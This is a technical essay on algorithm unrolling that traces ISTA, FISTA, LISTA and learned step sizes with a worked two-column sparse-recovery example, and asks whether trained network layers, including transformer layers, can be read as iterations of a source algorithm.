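# What unrolled algorithms and learned solvers show about reading neural network layers as iterations

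## From an iterative algorithm to a trained network

Algorithm unrolling, or deep unfolding, builds a neural network from an iterative algorithm. An iterative algorithm starts from a guess and applies the same correction repeatedly until the guess hardly changes. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. To unroll an algorithm, a researcher fixes the number of iterations, writes each iteration as one layer, and uses training to set some of the constants that would otherwise come from a formula. The original algorithm is called the network's source algorithm.

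Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, survey the uses of unrolling in signal and image processing. They describe a pass through the network as equivalent to running the algorithm for a finite number of steps, and the trained network as a "parameter optimized algorithm". That description assumes that training improves the algorithm's constants and leaves the rest of it unchanged. Unrolled networks are a good place to check this assumption because they can be compared line by line with the source algorithm. The answer also matters for ordinary networks, which were not built from an algorithm but whose layers some researchers read as the steps of one.

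### The Lasso and the ISTA step

Most of the theory concerns sparse recovery, where the task is to recover an unknown vector x with few non-zero entries from measurements b = Ax, usually with some noise. The measurement matrix A, also called a dictionary, is known. In practice x has many more entries than b, so infinitely many vectors fit the measurements equally well, and x can be singled out only by using the fact that it is sparse.

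The Lasso turns this into a minimisation problem:

minimise over x: ½‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖₁

Here ‖Ax − b‖² is the squared error of the fit, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how strongly large coefficients are penalized. The absolute value penalty produces exact zeros because it grows at rate λ however small the coefficient is, so a coefficient that reduces the error at a lower rate ends up at zero. A squared penalty barely grows near zero, so it leaves small coefficients nonzero.

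The absolute value also has a kink at zero, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply. The lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) use the standard workaround of treating the smooth and kinked parts of the objective separately. This gives the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), and the derivation has three steps.

The squared error alone has gradient Aᵀ(Ax(k) − b) at the current guess x(k), where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. We can approximate the squared error by its tangent at x(k) plus a quadratic term, (L/2)‖x − x(k)‖². If L is at least the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, this approximation is never below the squared error, so lowering the approximation plus the penalty cannot raise the Lasso objective.

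Completing the square shows that, up to a constant, the stand-in plus the penalty equals (L/2)‖x − v‖² + λ‖x‖₁. Here v = x(k) + (1/L)Aᵀ(b − Ax(k)), the point that a plain gradient step of size 1/L would reach.

What remains splits into one small problem per coordinate: minimise ½(x − v)² + (λ/L)|x|. If the answer is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives x = v − λ/L, which is consistent only when v is larger than λ/L. The negative case mirrors this, and for every v between −λ/L and λ/L the answer is 0. So the solution moves v towards zero by λ/L and stops at zero if it would cross. This operation is soft-thresholding, and one ISTA step is therefore

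x(k+1) = soft-threshold( x(k) + (1/L)Aᵀ(b − Ax(k)) ), with threshold λ/L.

### Two steps by hand

A very small example makes the behaviour visible. Let A have the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), let the true code be (1, 0), and let there be no noise, so that the measurement b is simply (1, 0). Take λ = 0.1. The matrix AᵀA has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so L = 1.6 and the threshold is 0.1/1.6 = 0.0625. (With two measurements and two unknowns one could just invert A. Real problems do not allow that, but the arithmetic of ISTA is the same.)

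The iteration starts from x(0) = (0, 0). The measurement has inner product 1 with the column (1, 0) and 0.6 with the column (0.6, 0.8). Dividing by 1.6 gives (0.625, 0.375), and soft-thresholding gives x(1) = (0.5625, 0.3125). The second coefficient should be zero, but it is positive because its column points partly in the same direction as the measurement, and the first step does not correct for this overlap.

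In the next step the residual b − Ax(1) is (0.25, −0.25), and its inner products with the columns are 0.25 and −0.05. Dividing these by 1.6, adding x(1) and soft-thresholding gives x(2) = (0.656, 0.219). The right coefficient rises by about 0.094 and the wrong one falls by the same amount.

| Point | Coefficients | Lasso cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.5000 |
| After step 1 | (0.5625, 0.3125) | 0.1500 |
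| After step 2 | (0.656, 0.219) | 0.1254 |
| After step 8 | (0.887, 0) | 0.0951 |
| Lasso solution | (0.9, 0) | 0.0950 |
| True code | (1, 0) | 0.1000 |

*Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem* (Tao, Boley and Zhang, 2015) gives optimality conditions that can be used to confirm that (0.9, 0) is the solution. At a minimum, the inner product of each column with the residual must equal λ times the sign of the coefficient if the coefficient is non-zero, and must lie between −λ and λ if it is zero. At (0.9, 0) the residual is (0.1, 0) and the inner products are 0.1 and 0.06, so both conditions hold.

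In the last two rows of the table, the true code has a higher Lasso cost than the Lasso solution, so an algorithm that minimises the Lasso cost exactly still ends 0.1 away from the true code. Soft-thresholding pulls the surviving coefficient towards zero along with the others. A smaller λ would reduce this bias but not remove it.

### Convergence rates

Each ISTA step takes little computation, but the algorithm converges slowly, which is why people wanted to train it. Three terms describe how fast such methods converge.

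Convergence is sublinear when the error falls like a power of 1/k, where k counts the steps. It is linear when every step multiplies the error by a constant factor below one. (The name is confusing because the error falls exponentially; its logarithm falls in a straight line.) In second-order convergence, each step roughly squares the error. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to one millionth takes a million steps at a rate of 1/k, a thousand at 1/k², twenty if each step halves the error, and three if each step squares it, starting from 0.1.

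Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that the gap between ISTA's current objective value and the minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. They also introduced FISTA (fast ISTA) and proved a rate of 1/k² for it. FISTA applies the same gradient step and soft-thresholding, but starts each step from x(k) plus a multiple of x(k) − x(k−1), a point a little further along the direction of the last move. This adds negligible computation. The multiple is zero at first, so in the example above FISTA would produce the same first two iterates as ISTA and differ only from the third onward.

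These guarantees cover the worst case and can be loose. Melnyk and Neumayer give the bound for the accelerated method as 2L/(K+1)² times the squared distance from the starting point to the solution. After two steps on the example, the bound is 0.288 and the actual gap is 0.030.

Tao and colleagues showed that ISTA and FISTA both converge linearly once they are close enough to the solution, so it would also be wrong to call ISTA "sublinear" without qualification. They found that FISTA is often the slower of the two at that stage, and suggest switching back to ISTA towards the end. *Thresholding gradient methods in Hilbert spaces* (Garrigos, Rosasco and Villa, 2017) proves that ISTA converges linearly on the Lasso with no assumption on the matrix. This happens because after finitely many steps ISTA has confined the non-zero coefficients to a fixed finite set, and the problem is much better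 behaved from then on.

The two-column example shows this change. For the first seven steps, both coefficients are non-zero, and each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance to (0.9375, −0.0625), a point the iterates never reach. At step eight the second coefficient becomes exactly zero. From then on, each step shrinks the error in the first coefficient to 0.375 of its previous size.

The results are compatible. The 1/k guarantee holds from the first step on every problem, whereas the linear phase may start late and its factor may be so close to one that convergence is still very slow. Beck and Teboulle cite a proof that the eventual rate of ISTA can be arbitrarily bad. When later papers claim that a trained network converges linearly and ISTA does not, the claim applies to the iterations before the set of non-zero coefficients stops changing.

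### ISTA written as a layer

Multiplying out the bracket in the ISTA step and collecting terms gives

x(k+1) = soft-threshold( W1 b + W2 x(k) ), with W1 = (1/L)Aᵀ and W2 = I − (1/L)AᵀA,

where I is the identity matrix. Nothing has changed except the bookkeeping, but this is already a neural network layer: matrices, a sum, and a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry. The nonlinearity is even a familiar one in disguise. The standard choice in modern networks is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and soft-thresholding with threshold θ is ReLU(v − θ) − ReLU(−v − θ). One departure from a textbook network is that b enters afresh at every layer, through W1, instead of only at the bottom.

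In the example, W1 has rows (0.625, 0) and (0.375, 0.5), and W2 has rows (0.375, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.375). Because of the negative entries in W2, a positive first coefficient lowers the second at the next step, and vice versa. This correction is needed because the two columns overlap and should not both account for the same part of the measurement.

### LISTA

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, stacked a few copies of this rewritten step and trained the matrices. They wanted to compute sparse codes faster. Vision researchers at the time used sparse codes of image patches as features for recognising objects, but this meant solving a Lasso problem for every patch of every image, which was too slow for real-time use.

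Their network, learned ISTA (LISTA), computes W1 b and soft-thresholds it, then repeats the step above T times. The matrices W1 and W2 and a vector of thresholds are free parameters shared by all layers, so the network is in effect a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps. One iteration means one use of W2, so the two hand-worked steps above have the same form as a one-iteration LISTA.

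For training data, they cut 10 by 10 pixel patches from natural images, subtracted each patch's mean and normalised its variance. They learned two dictionaries from these patches, one with 100 columns and one with 400. For each patch they computed the exact Lasso solution with λ = 0.5 by coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time and needs less computation than FISTA to reach a given accuracy. They trained the network to minimise the squared distance between its output and that solution, using back-propagation to compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.

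They measured the same squared distance on the trained networks:

| Dictionary | FISTA, one iteration | One trained matrix and soft-thresholding, no iteration | LISTA, one iteration | LISTA, three | LISTA, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 columns | 21 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 columns | 22 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match a single LISTA iteration when the dictionary had 100 columns, and 35 when it had 400. Gregor and LeCun concluded from this that LISTA is "roughly 20 times faster" for approximate solutions, a figure that surveys still repeat.

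The 35-fold saving is in iterations, and the saving in computation is smaller. W2 is a square matrix with one row and column per coefficient, and with 400 coefficients, a full multiplication by it takes about twice as much computation as a FISTA step through A and Aᵀ. A rough count of multiplications, including the initial pass, gives a saving closer to 14-fold. That is still large, and the computation for W2 could also be reduced, since deleting about 80% of its entries raised the error only from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

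Much of the gain from training here came from a better first guess. A single trained matrix followed by soft-thresholding, with no iteration, already beats one FISTA iteration by a factor of four to six. Further layers help, but with 400 columns, going from one iteration to seven removes only a third of the error.

Gregor and LeCun treated coordinate descent in the same way, and the learned version needed 5 iterations to reach the error that the original reached in about 100. On handwritten digits, features from ten learned iterations gave a classification error of 2.32%, compared with 5.24% for ordinary coordinate descent stopped after ten iterations and 2.15% for coordinate descent run to convergence. Initializing the matrices with the values from coordinate descent, instead of random ones, improved the networks with many iterations. It seemed to make those with few iterations worse, though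 Gregor and LeCun did not show the data for that.

Gregor and LeCun argue that a truncated ISTA with learned matrices can beat ISTA with derived matrices because the derived matrices have to work for every possible input, while the network only needs to do well on inputs like those it was trained on, here natural image patches. They add that ISTA was never optimal when stopped early, since its matrices were not derived to give the best result after three steps. However, the network is not guaranteed to keep improving, or to stay near the solution, if it is run for more steps than it had in training.

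Later versions moved further from ISTA by giving each layer its own matrices and thresholds. In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) used 16 layers for vectors with 500 entries and 250 measurements. That network has about six million trainable parameters, while plain ISTA has only λ to tune. With that many parameters, the network could compute something other than ISTA, although trained matrices tend to settle into the relation W2 = I − W1A, known as weight coupling.

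### Two training targets

What counts as a good output depends on the network's training target, and papers on unrolling differ in their targets more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

One can train a network to minimize the Lasso objective evaluated at its output, which requires the measurements and the matrix A but not the true sparse vectors. One can also train it to minimize the squared distance between its output and the sparse vector x that produced b. This requires knowing x, which is easy in simulations, where one draws a random sparse x, multiplies it by A to get b, and keeps the pair. Chen and colleagues trained this way, as do Melnyk and Neumayer in their lecture notes.

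Gregor and LeCun trained towards the Lasso minimiser, which is strictly neither of these targets. They had little choice with image patches, which have no true code. Their target still belongs with the Lasso cost, because perfect training on either would give the same output. When training is imperfect, the two can rank outputs differently. In the two-column example, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are equally far from the minimiser (0.9, 0), but their Lasso costs are 0.100 and 0.104.

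A network trained on the Lasso cost and a network trained on true codes have different targets. For the measurement (1, 0), the first should output (0.9, 0) and the second should output (1, 0). If the second network succeeds, it will be more accurate than any exact Lasso solver but will score worse on the Lasso cost. It makes little sense to say that this network solves the Lasso faster than ISTA, because its target is no longer the Lasso solution. Whether a trained network can be called a faster ISTA therefore depends on which of the two outputs its training rewarded.

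### Transformers and the layers-as-iterations reading

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, did not come from unrolling. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or other items, and keeps a vector for each one, called the running state. Each layer adds to this state instead of replacing it. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention multiplies each token's state by matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then takes inner products between one token's query and the keys of the others to get scores, and a function called softmax converts these into positive weights that sum to one. The layer uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the token's state. The MLP applies two matrices, with a nonlinearity between them, to each token's state separately, and the layer adds the output to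 that state.

Transformers can do in-context learning, which means solving a new task from examples in the prompt without changing the network's weights. Given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, a language model will often supply the French. Researchers study this ability with numerical tasks, where the right answer is known. The prompt lists pairs of an input vector and an output number, all generated by one hidden vector x, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. If each input is a row of A and each output is the matching entry of b, finding x is the problem from the earlier pages. When x is sparse, the problem is sparse recovery, and some researchers have written down transformer weights for it by hand.

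Theoretical work on such tasks often uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The layer then adds a sum over tokens of (query · key) × value. Queries, keys and values are all linear in the running states, so the result is a polynomial of degree three in them, which is far easier to analyse. The sum also has the form of a gradient. A gradient step on the squared error uses Aᵀ(b − Ax), which is the sum over examples of each row of A multiplied by its residual. In the two-column example the rows are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). At the second step the residuals are 0.25 and −0.25, and the sum is 0.25 × (1, 0.6) − 0.25 × (0, 0.8) = (0.25, −0.05), as before. A softmax weight cannot equal −0.25, so results for linear attention do not carry over to real transformers without further argument.

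The layers-as-iterations reading is the claim that successive layers of a network carry out successive steps of one iterative algorithm. Several similarities make it attractive. ISTA adds corrections to a current guess, and a transformer adds to a running state. Attention can sum over examples as a gradient does, an MLP with ReLUs can soft-threshold, and more layers usually give better answers, as more iterations do. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) hold a strong version of this view in their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They interpret transformers and the main image-recognition networks mathematically as unrolled optimisation algorithms whose layers find a progressively more compressed representation of the data, and they use this idea to design new architectures.

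A derivation of this sort shows that an architecture could run an optimisation algorithm, but not that the trained weights do. The additive form is also weak evidence, since any sequence of vectors can be written as a starting point plus successive differences. For LISTA, we can measure how far the trained matrices have moved from (1/L)Aᵀ and I − (1/L)AᵀA. An ordinary transformer starts from random weights, so it has no original algorithm to compare against. If training changes an algorithm that was built into a network, we may have even less reason to expect one in a network where nobody built one in.

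## The view that a trained unrolled network still runs its source algorithm

The most cautious view is that training tunes an algorithm's constants and leaves the algorithm running. Much of the unrolling literature assumes this and calls the networks interpretable for that reason. Monga and colleagues write that the layers "naturally inherit interpretability" from the iteration. Their comparison table rates the interpretability of unrolled networks and iterative algorithms as "high" and that of generic deep networks as "low". General surveys repeat this judgement. Gao and Guan (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning*, put unrolling among the "inherently interpretable" methods, rather than those that try to explain a network after it is built.

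"Interpretable" can describe a network's architecture, its parameters or its computation, and each claim needs different evidence. Every layer of the architecture has the form of one iteration, but this is true by construction and would be true even if the matrices held random numbers. The parameters are interpretable when each trained number has a known role, such as a step size or a threshold. This is plausible for a network with twenty trained numbers and much less so for one with six million.

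The strongest claim is that, after training, the layers still compute successive estimates of the solution to the original problem, by the original rule. This is the claim relevant to ordinary networks, and training can make it false. In *Deep Unfolding*, Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) write that each iteration of an iterative algorithm has a clear mathematical meaning and that the intermediate values are often improving estimates of the answer. They present unrolling as a way to keep these properties.

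How much of the source algorithm survives also depends on which parts of the network are trained. The most limited design that Shlezinger and colleagues describe trains only the solver's settings, such as its step sizes, and in their view fully preserves the algorithm's structure. Designs that train more may learn the constants of the objective separately for each layer, add a learned correction to each update, or replace part of the update with a small neural network. *Physically Interpretable Multi-Degradation Image Restoration via Deep Unfolding and Explainable Convolution* (2025) objects that networks of this last kind assign a physical meaning to each iteration while most of the processing remains a "black box". Monga and colleagues concede that a network with different parameters in each layer departs slightly from the source algorithm and may lose the algorithm's convergence guarantees.

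LISTA is a useful test because it has no extra neural modules and its matrices are unconstrained, so if ISTA steps reappear in a trained LISTA, the design did not require them.

### What a layer must do at the solution

Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, give the best argument that they do reappear. They consider a layer that already satisfies weight coupling, so that it corrects its input using the current residual:

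x(k+1) = soft-threshold( x(k) + αWᵀ(b − Ax(k)) ), with threshold βλ.

Training learns the matrix W, which has the same shape as A, and two positive numbers α and β. ISTA is the case W = A and α = β = 1/L. The columns of A are distinct and have length one. Every measurement b is scaled so that its largest inner product with a column is 1, and λ lies between 0 and 1, which rules out the trivial case where the Lasso solution is zero.

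An algorithm that solves the Lasso should stay at the solution once it gets there, so a layer that receives the exact solution should return it unchanged. ISTA does this because its two steps cancel at the solution. For a positive coefficient, the inner product of its column with the residual is λ, so the gradient step raises the coefficient by λ/L and soft-thresholding lowers it by λ/L. A layer with a different matrix W has to produce the same cancellation.

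Suppose that coefficient j of the solution is positive, and write r for the residual, Wⱼ for column j of W and Aⱼ for column j of A. The layer leaves the coefficient alone only if αWⱼᵀr = βλ. The optimality condition of the Lasso is Aⱼᵀr = λ. Multiplying the second equation by β and subtracting gives

(αWⱼ − βAⱼ)ᵀ r = 0.

This equation only rules out a component of αWⱼ − βAⱼ along one particular residual, so plenty of matrices would pass the test for a single measurement. The argument becomes powerful when the layer has to pass for every measurement. Take b equal to column Aⱼ plus a short vector ε perpendicular to it. For all of these measurements the Lasso solution is the same, with 1 − λ in position j and zeros elsewhere, and the residual is λAⱼ + ε. (Here "short" means shorter than λ(1 − c), where c is the largest overlap between column j and any other column. This keeps the other inner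 products below λ, so the other coefficients stay at zero.)

With ε = 0, the equation shows that αWⱼ − βAⱼ has no component along Aⱼ. Letting ε point in each perpendicular direction shows that it has no component in those directions either. It must therefore be zero. The same holds for every column, so

(α/β)W = A.

With this substitution, the layer computes x(k) + βAᵀ(b − Ax(k)) and soft-thresholds the result at βλ. This is an ISTA step whose size, β, is the only parameter left to learn.

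In the two-column example, two measurements are enough to fix the direction of W's first column. The overlap between the columns of A is 0.6 and λ is 0.1, so ε can have length up to 0.04. The measurements (1, 0) and (1, 0.03) both have the solution (0.9, 0), with residuals (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.03). Let the first column of W be (w₁, w₂). The layer leaves the solution unchanged for the first measurement only if 0.1αw₁ = 0.1β, and for the second only if 0.1αw₁ + 0.03αw₂ = 0.1β. So w₂ = 0 and αw₁ = β, and the first column of W points along (1, 0), as the first column of A does.

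### From one layer to a deep network

A network of finite depth never reaches the solution exactly, so Ablin and colleagues extend the result to an endless sequence of layers. They assume that the layers' parameters converge as depth increases, and that the output after t layers approaches a Lasso solution as t grows, uniformly over all the scaled measurements. The input and output of a late layer are then both very close to the same solution. By continuity, the limiting layer leaves every solution unchanged, so it must be an ISTA step. Ablin and colleagues conclude that the deep layers of any LISTA network that converges to Lasso solutions become ISTA steps with learned step sizes.

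These assumptions are quite demanding. Training on the Lasso cost gives some reason to expect convergence. The network could use ISTA's own constants, so a perfectly trained network does no worse on average than ISTA with the same number of steps, and ISTA's cost approaches the minimum as the steps increase. But this argument covers only the average over the training distribution, while the theorem requires the output to be close to the solution for every scaled measurement, including unusual ones. The theorem also requires this closeness after every sufficiently large number of layers, whereas training a 40-layer network usually scores only the output of layer 40. Nothing in the training forces the parameters to converge across layers either.

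Ablin and colleagues generated a random matrix with 10 rows and 20 columns, trained a 40-layer LISTA on 1,000 measurements, and measured the size of αW − βA at each layer. They report that the difference tends to zero in the deep layers. The main text gives λ = 0.1 and the appendix gives 0.05, but the prediction is the same for both values.

This evidence is direct because it comes from the weights and not just the outputs, but it covers only one small problem. The measure also has a weakness, because αW − βA is small for any matrix W if α and β are tiny. A layer that hardly does anything could therefore seem to match ISTA. If the network started from ISTA's constants, its last layers could also look like ISTA because training had barely moved them. The evidence would be more convincing if the network started from random matrices and ended at ISTA.

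In the same paper, Ablin and colleagues also trained ALISTA on the Lasso objective. ALISTA is a variant of LISTA that computes one matrix from A in advance and trains only step sizes and thresholds. That matrix does not line up with A, so the theorem implies that the network cannot converge to Lasso solutions. It did not converge in their experiment, which supports the theorem.

### Why the steps can be longer

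If the deep layers differ from ISTA only in their step sizes, there must be room to improve on ISTA's step of 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. That step is safe whichever direction the guess moves in, but a sparse guess does not move in all directions. If the current guess and the next one both have their non-zero coefficients inside a set S, only the columns of A in S affect how the squared error changes between them. The relevant constant is then L_S, which is computed like L but from those columns alone. It is never larger than L, and for a small set it can be much smaller.

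For random Gaussian matrices, Ablin and colleagues give a formula for the ratio L_S/L when the problem is large. Let γ be the number of columns divided by the number of rows, and ζ the fraction of columns in S. The ratio tends to

((1 + √(ζγ)) / (1 + √γ))².

With four times as many columns as rows and 5% of the columns in use, this is about 0.23, so the safe step is more than four times as long as ISTA's.

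They turn this into an algorithm called Oracle-ISTA. At each iteration it finds the set S of non-zero coefficients, computes L_S and tries a step of size 1/L_S. If the new guess has non-zero coefficients only inside S, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise it discards the guess and takes an ordinary step of size 1/L. The check is necessary because the tighter bound holds only for points whose non-zero coefficients all lie in S. With this check, the Lasso cost never rises, and if the solution is unique the algorithm finds the right set after finitely many steps. From then on it converges at ISTA's usual rates with L_S in place of L.

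In the two-column example, Oracle-ISTA and ISTA take identical steps until step eight, when the guess is (0.8875, 0). Only the first coefficient is nonzero, and its column has length one, so L_S = 1, compared with L = 1.6 for both columns. A step of size 1 moves the first coefficient to 0.8875 + 0.1125 = 1, and soft-thresholding at 0.1 brings it to 0.9. The second coefficient would move to 0.0675, which is below the threshold, so it stays at zero and Oracle-ISTA accepts the step. Oracle-ISTA reaches the exact Lasso solution at step nine, while ISTA only keeps getting closer.

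On random matrices with 100 rows and 200 columns, Oracle-ISTA always needed fewer iterations than ISTA to get extremely close to the minimum. It beat FISTA only when λ was large and the solutions therefore very sparse. However, it has to compute an eigenvalue for each new set S, which takes a lot of computation on large problems.

SLISTA (step-LISTA) avoids this problem by learning the step sizes. It is ISTA with one trained number per layer, which serves as the step size and also sets the threshold. By comparison, a coupled LISTA layer has 16,386 trained numbers for a matrix with 64 rows and 256 columns. Ablin and colleagues trained a 20-layer SLISTA on a 10 by 20 problem and compared its steps with the values of 1/L_S for the iterates at each layer. The learned steps grew as 1/L_S grew, so they roughly matched the steps that the theory recommends.

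They then compared the networks on two matrices with 64 rows and 256 columns, one random and one made of images of handwritten digits. They trained on the Lasso cost with 10,000 measurements and tested on another 10,000. At λ = 0.8, SLISTA did best on both matrices. At λ = 0.1, LISTA did best, because the solutions have more non-zero coefficients and the steps can't be made much longer. I think the first result is the strongest support for the view that training only tunes the algorithm, since adding thousands of free parameters per layer did not help. The second result shows that this depends on sparsity. In the less sparse case, the free matrices improve the results in a way that better step sizes for ISTA cannot.

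SLISTA also lacks Oracle-ISTA's safety check, so it applies the same step to every input, including inputs whose iterates are denser than those in training. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) reports that learned ISTA step sizes performed much worse on Lasso problems from outside the training distribution. The learned schedule still solved many of these problems well, and the poor result apparently came from a small number on which it diverged. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) found that other learned schedules for the Lasso contain individual steps far above the largest constant step that guarantees convergence. A network can thus have ISTA's form and interpretable parameters without ISTA's convergence guarantee.

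### What the early layers gain

The theorem of Ablin and colleagues does not cover the early layers. *Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via Matrix Factorization* (Moreau and Bruna, 2016) had already offered an explanation of what those layers gain from training and why the gain runs out.

Moreau and Bruna's explanation concerns the Gram matrix AᵀA, whose entries are the inner products of A's columns. ISTA approximates the squared error with a quadratic that curves equally in every direction, which fits poorly when the Gram matrix has both large and small eigenvalues. Rotating the coordinates can give a better fit, so Moreau and Bruna look for an approximation AᵀA ≈ QᵀΣQ, where Q is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix) and Σ is diagonal. In the rotated coordinates the problem still separates by coordinate, as in ISTA, but each coordinate now has its own curvature.

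The problem is the penalty. Rotating a vector changes the sum of its absolute values, so the layer penalises ‖Qx‖₁ when it should penalise ‖x‖₁. Moreau and Bruna bound the gap between the Lasso cost after the step and the minimum cost by

½ (x(k) − x\*)ᵀ R (x(k) − x\*) + δ(x\*) − δ(x(k+1)),

where x\* is the Lasso solution, R = QᵀΣQ − AᵀA is the error of the factorisation, and δ(x) = λ(‖Qx‖₁ − ‖x‖₁) is the distortion of the penalty. The bound holds when R has no negative eigenvalues. Choosing Q from the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix makes R zero but may distort the penalty badly. Choosing no rotation at all removes the distortion, and with all curvatures set to L it gives back ISTA, with a large R.

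The best compromise changes as the iterates approach the solution, because the term with R shrinks with the square of the distance to the solution while the distortion shrinks more slowly. Far from the solution, rotating helps more than the distortion hurts, but near it the distortion dominates and the best Q approaches no rotation, which gives ISTA.

The two-column example shows this. The eigenvectors of its Gram matrix lie at 45 degrees to the axes, and the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. One rotated step from zero gives (0.779, 0.133), with a Lasso cost of 0.107. One ISTA step gives a cost of 0.150, and ISTA needs four steps to get below 0.107. But repeating the rotated step leaves the estimate at (0.779, 0.133), because that point is the exact minimum of the problem with the distorted penalty. To get closer to the Lasso solution, (0.9, 0), the network has to go back to something like ISTA.

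Moreau and Bruna tested the account with FacNet, a version of LISTA whose layers must have the rotated form. It has about half as many free parameters as LISTA. On random matrices with 64 rows and 100 columns it performed nearly as well as LISTA, so the factorisation explains most of the gain there. They also compared the networks with ISTA started from a learned first guess. ISTA did about as well as the learned networks at the first layer and then fell behind, so training improved the later layers as well as the starting point.

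They also built a matrix for which the explanation predicts failure, taking its columns from the Fourier transform. This transform spreads a sparse vector over many coordinates, so no rotation both simplifies the Gram matrix and preserves the penalty. The first layer still gained from a better starting point, but later layers gained nothing, and after four layers LISTA and FacNet performed the same as ISTA. This result supports the explanation because it correctly predicted a failure as well as fitting LISTA's successes. It does not prove that trained LISTA layers contain rotations that simplify the Gram matrix and preserve the penalty, because different computations can perform equally well.

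On the matrices where training helped, the gains shrank with each added layer, and Moreau and Bruna concluded from the cost curves that the last layers behave as ISTA steps. Many different updates could lower the cost at ISTA's rate, so the curves are weaker evidence than the weights that Ablin and colleagues measured three years later. The two papers agree but use different arguments. Moreau and Bruna's bound explains why departures from ISTA stop being useful near the solution, and Ablin and colleagues' fixed-point argument shows that such departures are impossible in the limit.

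### How far the case reaches

All of this assumes that the network should output the Lasso solution, but most unrolled networks do not have this target. Of the 15 earlier works on learned sparse coding that Ablin and colleagues list, 13 trained towards given target vectors instead of minimising the Lasso objective directly. Gregor and LeCun used Lasso solutions as targets, so the theorem could still apply to their networks. It does not apply to networks trained on true codes, because a good layer in such a network need not leave the Lasso solution unchanged.

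Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, isolated the effect of the training target by training only ISTA's step sizes, so every layer kept ISTA's structure. The network trained to minimise the Lasso cost reached nearly the same solution as ISTA in fewer steps. The network trained to match the true signals recovered them more accurately but failed to minimise the Lasso cost, so it was not a faster way to reach ISTA's solution.

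Step sizes alone can change the network's answer, even though the Lasso solution is a fixed point of an ISTA step of any size, because the network need not reach that solution. In the two-column example, a step of size 9 from (0.8875, 0) jumps over the Lasso solution and lands exactly on the true code (1, 0). That step suits this one measurement, but training can search for a schedule of step sizes whose overshoots help on average. Shlezinger and colleagues note that step sizes often don't affect the answer of an algorithm that runs to convergence, but do affect it when the algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps, as every unrolled network does.

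Even a network trained to minimize the original cost can be expected to reach the same answer as its source algorithm, only faster, only if the cost has no misleading local minima. Nagahisa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients, which creates such minima. Training improved the final answer with either target, so the trained network found better minima than the source algorithm. The network trained on the cost also performed better than the one trained on the other target when the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

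A trained unrolled network can also compensate for inaccuracies in the matrix A, as Melnyk and Neumayer point out. This is useful when the model of the measurements is slightly wrong, but the network is then no longer solving the Lasso problem for the A it was given, and there is no reason to expect its W to align with that A.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of layers goes to infinity, but networks in practice often have only 10 to 20. Ablin and colleagues do not give a number of layers after which the weights must be close to ISTA's. Moreau and Bruna found that they could not estimate how many layers of adapted steps come before the ISTA-like phase without further assumptions about the shape of the cost function. On images of handwritten digits, their 12-layer network matched more than 1,000 iterations of ISTA. Twelve ISTA steps of size 1/L could not have done that, so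 at least some of the layers must have been considerably better than the original iteration. The evidence for ISTA is strongest in the layers that have the least error left to correct, and a 12-layer network may have few of those.

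## The view that training replaces the algorithm with a faster one

Moreau and Bruna's 12-layer network matched more than 1,000 iterations of ISTA, so training had clearly done more than adjust a step size. Chen and colleagues (2018) offer a theory of what else training can do. They consider networks that learn to output the true sparse vector, so the theorem that deep layers revert to ISTA does not apply. They derive conditions the weights must satisfy and prove that some weights make the error fall linearly from the first layer on. ISTA's general guarantee is only sublinear until its set of non-zero coefficients stops changing.

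### What a layer must do at the true vector

A LISTA layer computes soft-threshold(W1 b + W2 x(k)) with threshold θ, and here each layer has its own W1, W2 and θ. Suppose there is no noise, so b = Ax\*, where x\* now means the true vector, not the Lasso solution. Suppose also that the matrices W2 stay bounded and the outputs converge to x\* with depth, uniformly over all vectors with at most s non-zero entries of limited size. Chen and colleagues prove that W2 must then approach I − W1A, a relation called weight coupling, and that θ must approach zero.

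The proof rests on doubling the true vector. A late layer receives almost exactly x\* and returns almost exactly x\*, so we can treat both as exact. On the set S of non-zero coefficients, soft-thresholding subtracts θ times the sign of each coefficient, which gives

(I − W2 − W1A) x\* = −θ · sign(x\*), keeping only the rows and columns in S.

Replacing x\* with 2x\* doubles the left side but leaves the signs, and so the right side, unchanged. Both equations can hold only if both sides are zero. The threshold is therefore zero, and the matrix on the left sends every vector on S to zero, so its entries in S are all zero. If s is at least 2, every pair of coefficients lies in some S, so W2 = I − W1A in every entry.

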